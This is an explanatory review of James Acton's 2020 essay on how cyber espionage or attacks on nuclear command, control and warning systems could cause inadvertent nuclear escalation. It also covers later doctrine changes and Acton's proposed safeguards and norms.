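# James Acton's "Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation" (2020)

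## What is the essay about, and why does it treat cyber weapons as different?

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) is an essay by the physicist and nuclear policy scholar James M. Acton on how cyber operations during a conventional war could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Acton argues that a government fighting such a war might find an intruder in the computers that serve its nuclear forces and wrongly conclude that its enemy was trying to disable them. The intruder might only have been spying, the malicious code might have spread accidentally from another network, or a third country might have planted it. The government could still respond with nuclear threats or, in the worst case, nuclear weapons.

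When Acton wrote the essay, he was co-director of the nuclear policy programme at a Washington think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He still held that post in July 2026, when he published *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (2026) with Ankit Panda. He has a doctorate in theoretical physics from Cambridge and, according to his Carnegie Endowment profile (*James M. Acton*), is writing a book on the escalation risks of advanced non-nuclear weapons. The essay appeared in the Spring 2020 issue of Daedalus, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' quarterly, which publishes only invited articles. The contributors met once to plan the issue and again to review one another's work, according to *Meeting the Challenges of a New Nuclear Age* by the guest editors, Robert Legvold and Christopher Chyba (2020).

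### The systems at risk

To rely on its nuclear weapons, a government must be able to see an attack coming and get orders to its forces. Satellites and radars detect incoming missiles, other sensors follow what the enemy is doing, and transmitters, communication satellites and aircraft carry the orders. Specialists call all of this command, control, communication and intelligence, or C3I. Many authors call the nuclear part NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Some of it depends on surprisingly few satellites. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, counted six that the United States would rely on to detect a nuclear attack once older systems were retired, and four for communicating with its nuclear forces, with a handful of aircraft and ground stations as backup. General William Shelton, then a US space commander, acknowledged in 2014 that losing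 a single early-warning satellite could end the country's ability to monitor all potential missile launches continuously.

Many of these systems are dual-use, meaning that they serve both nuclear and non-nuclear operations. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles, and they also cue the defences that shoot down conventional ones. Russian radars warn of nuclear attack and also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites. China and Russia disclose much less than the United States does, so outsiders partly have to guess how far their systems mix the two roles. This mixing is called entanglement, a term that Acton (2019), in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, traces to the political scientist John Steinbruner. Steinbruner pointed out in 2000 that Russian early-warning radars would be close to any fighting in Central Europe and might come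 under conventional attack even in a minor conflict.

Entanglement is one route to inadvertent escalation, which Acton defines as escalation that results from military operations or threats not intended to be escalatory. A commander can deliberately order a strike that goes as planned and still provoke a response that nobody on the commander's side wanted or foresaw.

### The 2018 article, and what the essay adds to it

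Acton had worked out most of this argument two years earlier in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), an article in International Security. He argued that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten dual-use C3I systems in space or far from the battlefield, and that strikes on them could spark nuclear escalation in a war between the United States and either China or Russia. In the journal's policy brief, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, he listed the trends behind this: better anti-satellite, cyber and precision weapons; C3I systems with more digital parts and (in the American case) fewer spares; growing American reliance on dual-use equipment; and war plans that put more weight on attacking the other side's C3I. The result would be what he calls incidental attacks, in which one side hits a dual-use system to gain an advantage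 in the conventional war and, in passing, damages its enemy's ability to conduct nuclear operations.

Such an attack could cause escalation through crisis instability, an idea familiar from the Cold War. A government that fears, rightly or wrongly, that it will lose its nuclear weapons to a first strike is under pressure to use them while it still can, or to take steps that make their use more likely. Suppose the United States, at war with Russia, bombs Russian early-warning radars to protect its own satellites. Russian leaders could take the bombing for the start of a campaign against their nuclear missiles. In a 2018 policy paper, *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao suggest that Russia might then disperse its mobile missiles or issue nuclear threats, either of which could alarm Washington. They think that in extreme circumstances Russia might launch a limited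 nuclear strike to frighten the United States into backing down.

American leaders are, for now, fairly confident that nobody could disarm them. Acton introduced a second mechanism for their case, misinterpreted warning, in which a government reads interference with its C3I systems as the prelude to a nuclear attack even though it doesn't fear being disarmed. In his standard example, Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe, American defences intercept too many of them, and Russia attacks the early-warning satellites that cue those defences. Washington would see the loss of the satellites as preparation for a nuclear strike, because a country planning one would also want to disable them.

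The example had some basis in official policy. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out American nuclear policy, the Trump administration threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command, control and warning systems. Acton believed that no earlier American government had made that threat explicitly, and he called it disproportionate because an attack on satellites would almost certainly kill no one. In the most recent review, as Acton and Panda quote it, the role of nuclear weapons is to deter "strategic attacks", which include nuclear attacks and "other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". That wording is vaguer, but it still allows for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack.

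The 2020 essay relies on two of the three mechanisms in Acton's 2018 article. The third is the "damage-limitation window", in which American leaders might escalate because they feared losing their chance to limit the harm from a later nuclear exchange. Acton later added a preface so that readers wouldn't infer that he thought the United States could disarm China or Russia. He thinks it could not, but that its leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option.

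The essay's contribution is clearest in an endnote, where Acton observes that the earlier work dealt with dual-use systems, whereas cyber operations could produce misinterpreted warning even in C3I systems that serve only nuclear operations. If an enemy destroys a satellite that has only a nuclear role, it presumably has nuclear war in mind, and a government that draws that conclusion has not misread the attack. (Acton made much the same point about dedicated systems in his 2018 commentary on the posture review.) An intrusion into a purely nuclear network is harder to interpret, because it may be espionage, an accident or the work of someone else. Separating nuclear from conventional systems, the obvious remedy for entanglement, would therefore not remove the cyber version of the problem.

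Acton considers only how one nuclear-armed state might, without intending to escalate, threaten or interfere with another's nuclear forces or C3I systems by cyber means. He leaves out the possibility that a nihilistic terrorist group might try to set off someone else's nuclear weapon. He also leaves out cyber vulnerabilities in conventional forces, which could make a conventional war violent enough that nuclear use became more credible. He thinks both dangers probably exist but judges them less serious, without arguing the point at length. Nearly all his examples involve the United States, China and Russia. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), he had called it highly likely that entanglement creates similar risks between any pair of nuclear-armed states, but said he had not done the research needed to say how severe they were.

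### Six differences between cyber and other tools

Planners have worried about non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces since before the United States tested its first bomb, when the concern was Japanese air defences. Acton therefore has to show that cyber operations add something to a familiar problem. He grants that nuclear networks are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere, but notes that technical experts broadly agree that perfect security is impossible. He distinguishes cyber espionage, which collects data from a system without otherwise damaging it, from cyberattacks, which undermine the system's operation, usually by corrupting its data or making them unavailable. He then identifies six ways in which these tools differ from satellites, spy planes, missiles and bombs.

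An intruder inside an enemy's C3I network may be able to read secrets that no outside observer could obtain, such as the current locations of mobile missile launchers. Satellites are a poor substitute because no practical constellation of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one spot on the ground continuously. Acton notes that a state can limit what an intruder learns by not tracking its own launchers closely, or by feeding false positions to an intruder it has noticed. The risk of escalation arises because mobile missiles survive by being hard to find, so a government that believes its enemy is reading their positions has reason to fear losing them.

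When a bomb destroys a radar, the radar's owners know they are under attack. A well-designed cyber weapon can make the same loss look like a malfunction, or leave the system apparently working but giving false information. Acton's example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that the United States and Israel reportedly developed against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It damaged centrifuges while giving the plant's operators falsely reassuring readings. Natanz was an industrial site, but Acton reasonably infers that a nuclear command network could be deceived in a similar way. He says deception has always been part of war, but he thinks cyber weapons could make it more precise in real time and reach the most senior decision-makers directly. Leaders who know this can happen have less reason to be reassured when a warning system shows no attack, and more reason to suspect sabotage when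 a component fails.

The side effects of cyber weapons are harder to predict than those of physical weapons. A missile can miss a military target and hit the building next door, but geography confines the damage, and planners can often estimate the odds of a miss. Malware can spread to whatever connects to its target, and an attacker may have only a partial map of those connections. Testing does not help much, because sophisticated malware has to fit one particular target, and once the target's owners discover it they can clean their systems and close the hole. Simulations are only as good as the intelligence that goes into them. An operation against an enemy's conventional forces could therefore spread into a nuclear network without anyone intending it.

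Armed forces generally use a missile when someone authorises a strike, but they may plant malware in an adversary's network, or in the supply chain for its components, during peacetime and leave it dormant in case of a future war. The adversary may then find a weapon that has not gone off and carries no obvious sign of who made it. Acton finds the nearest physical parallel in unexploded ordnance, which is more a problem of irregular warfare and counterterrorism than of war between states. If a government discovers the code during a crisis, it has to decide whose it is before it has had time to find out, and the country it is already confronting is the natural suspect.

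Cyberattacks are generally easier to hide than other attacks, and those meant to have a lasting or delayed effect work only if they stay hidden. In their summary of the essay, Legvold and Chyba combine this point with the closely related difficulty of tracing an attack. Acton also argues that officials may be more inclined to approve operations they expect to go unnoticed, including some they would reject if they expected to be caught. This can lead to more intrusions into sensitive systems, any of which the enemy may discover at a bad moment.

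**Espionage that looks like attack.** Armed drones already blur the line between spying and attack, since the same aircraft can watch a target and strike it. The line is much harder to draw in a network. Working out whether malware can spy, sabotage or do both takes time, and in a fast-moving crisis leaders may have to act before their analysts finish. Even if analysts quickly and confidently found that the code could only collect data, the intruder could still use the same vulnerability to bring in something destructive until the defenders found and fixed it. Of the six differences, this one bears most directly on Acton's thesis, because it can lead to escalation without a technical failure or a third party. One government may order an intrusion that it considers a fairly harmless precaution, and the government that discovers it has no quick way of knowing that.

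## How could a cyber operation lead to nuclear use that nobody intended?

Acton describes five routes to inadvertent nuclear escalation. Two arise from fear of what an enemy's hackers might be able to do, and they can start even if the enemy hacks nothing. The other three, which he considers new in kind, start when the target of a real intrusion misjudges its purpose, its reach or who carried it out. Each route could end in nuclear use, but nuclear threats or the dispersal of mobile missiles would probably come first.

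### Fear of damage limitation

Damage limitation means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do, by destroying as many as possible before launch (counterforce) and intercepting the rest. The United States openly says it would try to do this in a nuclear war. Analysts believe Russia has a similar doctrine, and Acton thinks India may be moving towards one.

Cyber espionage against C3I networks might help an attacker find and strike mobile missiles, or collect targeting data that would help defences shoot down missiles and aircraft after launch. Cyber sabotage might also delay the launch itself. Acton dismisses the idea of a "kill switch" that would permanently shut down an enemy's nuclear C3I systems as fanciful, because the enemy could eventually find analogue or even non-electronic ways to give the launch order, and may have prepared some in advance. At best he expects a "pause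 button", which would probably work unevenly because nuclear-armed states likely run several overlapping C3I systems, and an attack would delay some forces longer than others. A pause would still give the attacker more time to destroy launchers, and missile defences would cope better with staggered retaliation than with a coordinated launch.

Nobody knows how well this would work in a war, partly because cyber weapons are hard to test, but fear of it could lead to escalation even if it wouldn't work. For example, Chinese officials who see the United States spending enormous sums on precision weapons and missile defences could reasonably assume that it has also bought the much cheaper cyber tools that would go with them. They may also rate those tools more highly than the Americans do. In a crisis, they might then fear that the United States was about to locate or disable part of their nuclear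 force, and feel pressure to move missiles, make threats or use a few nuclear weapons while they could.

Acton's evidence on whether Chinese and Russian leaders would fear cyber attacks on their nuclear command systems in a war is fairly thin, since most of it comes from scholars writing in peacetime. On China, he relies on Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who reported that Chinese analysts had shown "an acute awareness" of weaknesses in the country's nuclear C3I system, particularly to cyber intrusion. The Russian experts he cites disagree. Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov judged that the command systems of Russia's strategic forces were isolated, well protected and in all probability not vulnerable, although they thought the radio links to early-warning satellites were weaker. Sergey Rogov, an influential Russian scholar, said in 2016 that cyber weapons were probably the most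 dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they could paralyse the whole command system. Acton also cites news reports from 2014 that Russia had created cyber defence units for its nuclear forces, which suggests that somebody in the Russian military was worried.

American policy on damage limitation may be changing. In August 2026 NBC News reported on a Pentagon review of nuclear strategy led by Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), NBC reported that Colby wanted to de-emphasise the damage-limitation requirement, though not necessarily drop it. Colby also said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate", which Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, read as close to an acknowledgement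 of mutual vulnerability. If Acton is right, such a change reduces the danger only to the extent that Beijing and Moscow believe it is real.

### False positives

A government can wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces or C3I systems are under attack. Acton calls this a false positive, and it can happen even when no one has carried out a cyber operation. Cyberattacks can be so well hidden that, in the extreme case, a government might discover one only when it tried to launch its weapons and couldn't. Officials who doubt their ability to detect an attack would therefore get little reassurance from a network that seems to be working.

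Finding no sign of a cyberattack is reassuring only if monitoring would probably have caught one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russian officers in a crisis see a 20 per cent chance that American code is already at work in their network. If their monitoring would catch 95 per cent of such attacks, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If it would catch only 10 per cent, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. Finding nothing never makes an attack seem more likely, so for the officers to think one is likely, they must already be strongly suspicious, or something must go wrong that they can blame on an attack.

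If an ageing component fails in a warning system, a government already worried about hackers could mistake the failure for a cyberattack and face the same pressures as it would after a real one. Acton notes that the system's operators may have a motive to encourage this mistake, because they would otherwise be held responsible for the failure.

Early-warning systems have wrongly reported incoming missiles before. Such a mistake becomes clear when no missiles arrive, although the minutes beforehand may be very dangerous. When a state wrongly suspects a cyberattack, there is no similar moment when everyone can see that no attack is happening.

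Acton also worries about what governments might do in peacetime to ensure that their nuclear weapons would work when ordered. They might remove permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, for fear that hackers could use the locks to block an authorised launch. Or they might adopt predelegation, giving lower-level commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, in case an enemy cuts the commanders' links to national leaders.

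Predelegation creates two dangers. A commander who loses contact because of a local fault may mistake the fault for an attack and use the weapons in good faith, or a commander may use them in circumstances the government never approved. The second danger grows with the number of people who hold the authority. Fear of cyberattack encourages a particularly dangerous form of predelegation, because the officers who can order a launch without electronic communications are relatively junior and numerous.

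Acton's evidence about how officers might behave comes from Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who interviewed officers during the Cold War and found them inclined to regard a communications blackout as an attack. Acton calls the example dated and says that the United States no longer gives officers advance authority to launch and that newer technology has made a blackout far less likely. Russia's current doctrine, published in official English by its Foreign Ministry as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists centralised command over nuclear use as a principle and reserves the decision for the president. Public doctrine is weak evidence about secret wartime arrangements, but nothing in this one suggests that Russia has moved towards giving officers such authority.

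### Espionage taken for attack

Every nuclear-armed state has a good defensive reason to watch its rivals' nuclear forces, especially in a crisis, because it wants to know whether they are preparing to launch. Governments probably already use satellite images and intercepted signals for this, but hacking into a rival's networks might tell them more.

Suppose the United States spies on China's nuclear networks in this way during a confrontation over Taiwan, and Chinese defenders find the intruder. Because they can't quickly tell spying from sabotage, they may mistake the spying for an attack. Acton thinks they would be more likely to conclude that the United States wanted the option of disabling their weapons than that it had already begun disabling them. Either conclusion could make them fear for their nuclear deterrent.

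Even if the defenders correctly decide that the intruder is only spying, the discovery could still frighten them. An attacker would need to know where their launchers are to carry out a counterforce strike, and the intrusion proves that at least some of their defences have failed. Physical spying rarely provides such proof, since a government that camouflages its missiles generally can't tell whether the camouflage has worked until someone successfully attacks them. Better forensic analysis would therefore help with the first misunderstanding but do little about this fear, which rests on a correct reading of the code.

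The weak point in this chain of events is the timing. In War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that states try hard to keep such operations secret, so the chance of discovery during any particular crisis is relatively small. They add that cyber operations rarely do permanent damage and may therefore give a government little reason to fear for its command system. Their point about timing is fair, though defenders presumably search their networks harder in a crisis than at other times. Their point about damage doesn't answer Acton's second worry, because a government that thinks an enemy has located its launchers fears a missile attack, even if the cyber operation itself did no damage.

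### Malware that spreads into nuclear networks

A government may decide to avoid its enemy's nuclear networks and attack only those that serve conventional operations. Poor design, incomplete intelligence or a mistake in execution could still let the malware spread into nuclear networks. A target that found it there would have no particular reason to think it had arrived by accident.

Air-gapping, which means physically isolating a network from others, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Acton points out that every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. The C3I systems for nuclear and conventional operations may connect at these dual-use forces. Some governments haven't tried to separate the networks at all, and the early-warning and communications systems that the United States uses for both purposes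 probably connect directly to conventional networks.

Malware has spread between military networks of different sensitivity before. In 2008 malicious code got into US Central Command's network and "spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems", according to William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary. The Taipei Times (2010) reported that Lynn called it the most significant breach of American military computers ever. The Pentagon took nearly 14 months to remove the worm, according to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*. A nuclear command network would presumably be harder to infect, but the long clean-up suggests that a government might be slow to establish what had happened.

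In an invented example, the United States and Russia are fighting a conventional war in the Baltic region. American planners want to slow down a Russian brigade that is firing conventional missiles but could also fire nuclear ones. They avoid every system they know to be nuclear and put code into the brigade's maintenance software that alters records to list working launchers as unfit. Their map of the network doesn't show that technicians carry the same diagnostic laptops to a depot that services long-range nuclear missiles.

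Four days later, nuclear launchers begin to show up as unfit, and Russian defenders find the code. Their analysts ask for a week to work out what else it can do, but the general staff has to advise the president that evening. The staff infers that the United States is disabling Russia's nuclear forces before striking them. The president disperses the mobile missiles and issues a nuclear warning.

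American analysts see the launchers leaving their bases in satellite images. They don't know that their own code has spread, so Russia appears to be preparing for nuclear use without provocation. Washington raises the alert level of its nuclear forces, which looks like confirmation to Moscow. The two governments could still stop the escalation. A Russian analyst might recognise that the code was built for the brigade's software, or Washington might work out what had happened and explain. But Washington would then have to admit a secret operation to a wartime enemy, and Moscow would have to believe the explanation.

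### A third party's intrusion

Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party's action sets off escalation between two states. During the Cold War, American strategists occasionally suggested that China might fire nuclear weapons, probably from submarines, at one or both superpowers during a confrontation, hoping they would blame and destroy each other. Acton calls the idea absurd because a nuclear war would have been a disaster for China even as a bystander.

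A cyber operation could cause escalation even if nobody wants a war. China, Russia and North Korea each have their own reasons to break into American nuclear networks. Suppose North Korean hackers plant malware in one of them, and the United States discovers it during a crisis with China. China would be the obvious suspect, and the president might have to act before investigators could clear it. Acton notes that in a war, governments routinely have to assume who is responsible because they can't trace every attack.

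Acton's historical case is from February 1998, when the United States discovered intrusions into its military networks while preparing to bomb Iraq. He quotes the White House official Richard Clarke as saying that the government "assumed" Baghdad was responsible. According to Acton, the culprits turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

The reference to a Canadian seems to be a mistake. The National Security Archive (2023), which published documents on the case, names two teenagers from Cloverdale, California, guided by an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum. An FBI document in its collection records that both Californians confessed when agents searched their homes. CBS News reported that two of Tenenbaum's Israeli friends were also arrested.

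Officials may also have been less certain that Iraq was responsible than the word "assumed" implies. They suspected it because of the timing and because the intrusions came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, warned President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyber war, "perhaps by Iraq". The teenagers had reached only unclassified systems, although some of these held logistics data that the military needed to deploy its forces. Investigators also had about three weeks to find them. The case is good evidence that a government preparing for war will suspect the enemy it expects to fight. It is little evidence of whether the government would act on that suspicion, and no evidence of how it would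 react to an intruder in a nuclear network.

Even a long investigation can fail to identify who was behind a cyber operation, as the 2008 worm shows. An officer involved told a reporter, as quoted by Brookings, that some colleagues had wanted to hit back but "months later, we were still doing forensics". Russian hackers had used the code before, but the officer still couldn't say who was responsible.

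Third parties also intervene, without being asked, in wars that involve nuclear-armed states. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a group affiliated with the hacking collective Anonymous said it had shut down the control centre of Russia's space agency. Russia denied this but warned that a cyberattack on its satellites would justify war, as Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo relate in War on the Rocks. A state spying on Russian satellites would not announce itself as that group did.

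Acton admits that how strongly a government would react to a misattributed intrusion is open to debate. Leaders who know they may have the wrong culprit might hold back. But an intrusion into a nuclear network could look like the start of an all-out attempt to disarm its victim, whereas a Chinese nuclear strike in the Cold War scenario would necessarily have been limited.

### Why the same intrusion would alarm governments differently

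China and Russia already worry that the United States might be able to disarm them, so an American intrusion would tend to cause crisis instability.

American leaders have less of that fear, though Acton sees them as less confident about the future. For them, the more likely result is the misinterpreted warning he described in his 2018 article, but caused by malware in the early-warning system instead of an attack on satellites.

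Because these fears differ, making missiles harder to find would ease the Russian and Chinese fear much more than the American one, which is about what the enemy intends to do next.

### What governments have said they might do

Acton thought the nuclear threat in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review was disproportionate and could trap a president. If Russia or China attacked American satellites anyway, the president would have to either carry out the threat and risk mass slaughter, or hold back and cast doubt on other American nuclear threats. The Biden administration's 2022 review introduced the vaguer wording about "strategic-level attacks".

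Current policy is close to one of these, but it isn't clear which. The second Trump administration decided against a formal posture review. Colby told senators in March 2026 that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "was very good", as Liang reported in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (2026). In August Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told reporters that declaratory policy had not changed, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Arms Control Association (2026) takes this to mean that the United States would still consider using nuclear weapons first, in an emergency, in response to non-nuclear strategic attacks. The last formal text is Biden's, but Colby praised Trump's, which is the only one of the two that explicitly mentions attacks on early-warning systems.

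China, by contrast, promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", according to a 2019 defence white paper excerpted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026). Chinese leaders could keep that promise and still disperse their missiles in a crisis.

In June 2020, a few months after Acton's essay, Russia published a condition similar to the American one. It reserved the option to use nuclear weapons after an attack on critical government or military sites if disrupting them would undermine its nuclear forces' response. The condition was new to formal policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*. The condition doesn't mention cyberattacks, but the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich, whom Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo quote, described a wide consensus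 among Russian experts that it covers them.

The doctrine that replaced it in November 2024 keeps the condition and loosens another. Russia may now consider nuclear use after a conventional attack that poses a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity, where the earlier text required a threat to the state's very existence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. For cyber operations, the wording on infrastructure matters more, and the English versions differ. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), an unofficial American translation, has "a strike by an adversary". The Russian Foreign Ministry's version has "actions by an adversary affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure", which fits a cyber operation much more easily. The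 Russian word, *vozdeistvie*, means an action or influence on something, not necessarily by force. Read literally, the ministry's version requires only that the adversary has affected, not disabled, systems whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. A Russian official who had just found foreign code in one of those systems could argue that the condition had already been met.

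## What did Acton propose, and has any state agreed to it?

Acton recommends some steps a government could take alone and two norms it would have to agree on with its rivals. No nuclear-armed state appears to have adopted either norm. The United States has done some of the defensive work he recommends, though there is no sign that his essay prompted it.

### What a government can do alone

Acton's simplest advice is that nuclear-armed states should get better at keeping intruders out of their nuclear weapons, their C3I systems and the supply chains for both, at detecting those who get in, and at limiting the harm. Much of this work is technical, such as scanning networks and finding vulnerabilities. Some vulnerability is unavoidable, so he also wants governments to consider operating their nuclear forces in ways that make a successful intrusion less damaging.

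For example, a military could stop tracking its own mobile missiles once they disperse. When an American ballistic missile submarine is on a deterrence patrol, already only the submariners aboard know where it is. The practice is much older than cyber warfare, but it makes a spy in American C3I networks less likely to find the submarines. If China did the same with its missile launchers, its leaders would have less to fear when they discovered a spy in their network, because they would know it didn't contain the launchers' positions. Commanders who didn't know where their launchers were would presumably find it harder to protect them, a drawback Acton doesn't discuss.

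Acton also asks governments to be more cautious about their own cyber operations, especially those aimed at nuclear forces or C3I systems, including dual-use networks. He says that every route to escalation he describes, apart from false positives, involves a cyber operation by one state against another. That slightly overstates what restraint can achieve, since fear of damage limitation can also build up without any hacking.

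In practice, restraint would mean an internal review that weighs the escalation risk of a proposed operation against its military and intelligence benefits. Acton acknowledges that some governments may already have one. He expects that it will be difficult to decide which operations are risky enough to need review, and that reviewers may give too little weight to an unlikely catastrophe when the benefits are obvious and immediate. He therefore wouldn't leave the assessment to the people who propose, plan and carry out the operations alone. They generally have no training in judging how threatening a foreign government would find an intrusion or how it might react. He would add other experts, including intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign decision-makers.

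The officials who would have to manage any escalation would make the final decision. In the United States, civilians confirmed by the Senate would generally approve or reject these operations, but the president would decide on any that directly affected another country's nuclear forces or C3I systems. Planners would have to offer at least two options with different escalation risks, including at least one that left nuclear systems alone, so that the president could see what the riskier choice would gain. Advisers would also have to explain quickly both the technical details and how the adversary sees its own security. Acton admits that these steps are easier to suggest than to carry out and would need real support from the bureaucracy.

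Such a review should work best for planned espionage, where everyone involved knows the target is a nuclear network. It would do less about malware that spreads by accident. In the invented Baltic example, the planners avoided every system they knew to be nuclear, and a president would have had the same incomplete information. Catching that kind of mistake takes technical scrutiny. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) recommends that reviewers state whether they have low, medium or high assurance that a cyber tool will do what its makers intend and won't cause escalation or cascading effects.

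### Two possible norms

A secret review might make an American intrusion less likely, but Chinese and Russian leaders could not know that. Norms could give them some reassurance, although Acton considers norms harder to achieve.

Acton's more ambitious norm is a pledge between two or more states not to hack one another's nuclear forces and C3I systems, whether for espionage or attack. The more modest norm, which he thinks possible in the short term, is an assurance that only a head of state or government would decide to launch such an operation, including one against dual-use networks.

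The modest version would not ban any intrusions, but it might make them rarer, since a president has more to lose than an agency does if one goes wrong. It could also make a discovered intrusion more alarming. If Chinese officials believed the assurance and then found American code in a nuclear network, they would have to conclude that the president had approved it, rather than blame an overeager agency.

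Acton concedes that defining which systems the full pledge protects would be hard, mainly because some C3I systems are dual-use. Covering all the dual-use systems would require each side to give up cyber operations against radars and satellites that help its enemy fight a conventional war, but excluding them all would leave out the systems that a conventional war puts most at risk. A detailed list of protected systems would also reveal to an enemy which ones matter.

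Levite and colleagues considered a similar pledge between the United States and China and suggested several ways round this problem. The two governments could agree on a general description of core nuclear C3I systems, or each could give the other a list of selected systems. They could also promise to take extreme care without exchanging any list. Under that promise, a government that found an intruder in a system it considered core would notify the suspected state, which would have to withdraw or give a satisfactory explanation. Limiting any of these commitments to peacetime would make agreement easier, but the pledge would then lapse in the situation that Acton's essay is about.

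### Could retaliation enforce the pledge?

Acton accepts that nobody could verify the pledge in the traditional sense, but he thinks it might still be enforceable. A government tempted to break it would have to consider that its target, which would presumably be scanning its networks constantly, might find the intrusion and respond in kind. Deterrence could then take the place of the inspectors used in a conventional arms control agreement.

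This argument holds only if detection is fairly likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials value the intelligence from an intrusion at 10 and the harm they expect from retaliation at 50. They will go ahead unless they think the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. In a crisis the intelligence becomes more valuable, so it would take a higher chance of discovery to stop them. Yet Acton also argues that sophisticated cyberattacks may escape detection, and that officials are more willing to approve operations they expect to go unnoticed.

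Even after detecting malware, the victim has to work out which state is responsible before it retaliates. If the United States mistook North Korean malware for China's, it might punish China for breaking a promise it had kept. A state could also appear to have broken the pledge if malware it had aimed at a conventional network spread beyond it. In both cases, the pledge would make an already dangerous misunderstanding worse, because the victim would also think the other state had acted in bad faith.

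Retaliation in kind is also a problem because the victim would have to break into the violator's nuclear forces or C3I systems, which the pledge is meant to prevent. The violator would then find foreign code in its networks and have to judge whether it was limited retaliation or preparation for a nuclear strike. The threat would also deter some countries less than others. Chinese experts told Levite and colleagues that they doubted China could attack American nuclear C3I systems as effectively as the United States could attack China's. If they are right, fear of Chinese retaliation in kind would do little to restrain the United States.

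Retaliation might still discourage violations in peacetime, when investigators have months to trace an intrusion and a mistake is less likely to end in disaster. In a crisis, the notify-and-withdraw arrangement looks safer because it gives an innocent suspect the chance to deny responsibility and even help find the culprit. But the victim would have to reveal that it had found the intruder and then believe its adversary's response.

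### The precedents Acton relies on

Acton cites a 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping as evidence that norms can change behaviour in cyberspace. The two presidents promised that neither country would steal intellectual property by cyber means to give its companies a competitive advantage. In 2018 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center assessed that Chinese cyber activity was at "lower volumes" than before the agreement, and that most of it targeted defence contractors with security clearances or IT and communications firms. Acton infers that China had largely stopped hacking for commercial gain.

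Other American findings that year were less favourable. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, over a long hacking campaign against technology companies and others. The US government said it was concerned that this activity violated Xi's commitment. Both findings can be true, since China could have hacked less overall and still broken its promise. But Acton's phrase "largely ceased" seems too strong, and a fall in hacking after an agreement doesn't prove that the agreement caused it.

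Even if China had complied fully, the precedent would not show much about nuclear networks. The agreement banned theft for commercial purposes but did not restrict spying for national security. Acton's pledge would ban a kind of national security spying that he thinks governments have strong reasons to want. The 2018 assessment found that Chinese hackers were still targeting defence contractors, which are a closer parallel to a nuclear C3I system than ordinary companies are. Acton replies that states would have particularly strong incentives to comply with an agreement designed to prevent nuclear war. That is true, but in a crisis they would also have particularly strong incentives to look for signs that the other side was about to launch.

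Acton's other precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. For much of the Cold War, mutual inspections of their nuclear forces seemed far-fetched. By 2020 they had agreed to let inspectors count the warheads mounted on each other's long-range missiles. Acton sees the hotline as the modest first step in the stop-start process that led to these inspections. He grants that the breakthroughs of the late 1980s and early 1990s also needed political change in the Soviet Union, but doubts that the two sides could have made use of that change without an arms control process already under way.

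The analogy supports starting small, but it doesn't show that a small start would lead to further agreements, and Acton says there is no guarantee that it would. New START, the treaty that provided for the inspections he describes, expired in February 2026. A hotline is also easier to trust than an assurance about who authorises cyber operations, because each side can test a hotline by using it but can't see who authorises the other's operations.

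### What experts have proposed since

In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi offer nine detailed proposals to the United States, Russia and China. They describe cyber capabilities as one of the non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces, and judge that American nuclear C3I systems are almost certainly vulnerable to cyberattack. None of the proposals deals with cyber interference, although they define arms control broadly enough to include norms of behaviour.

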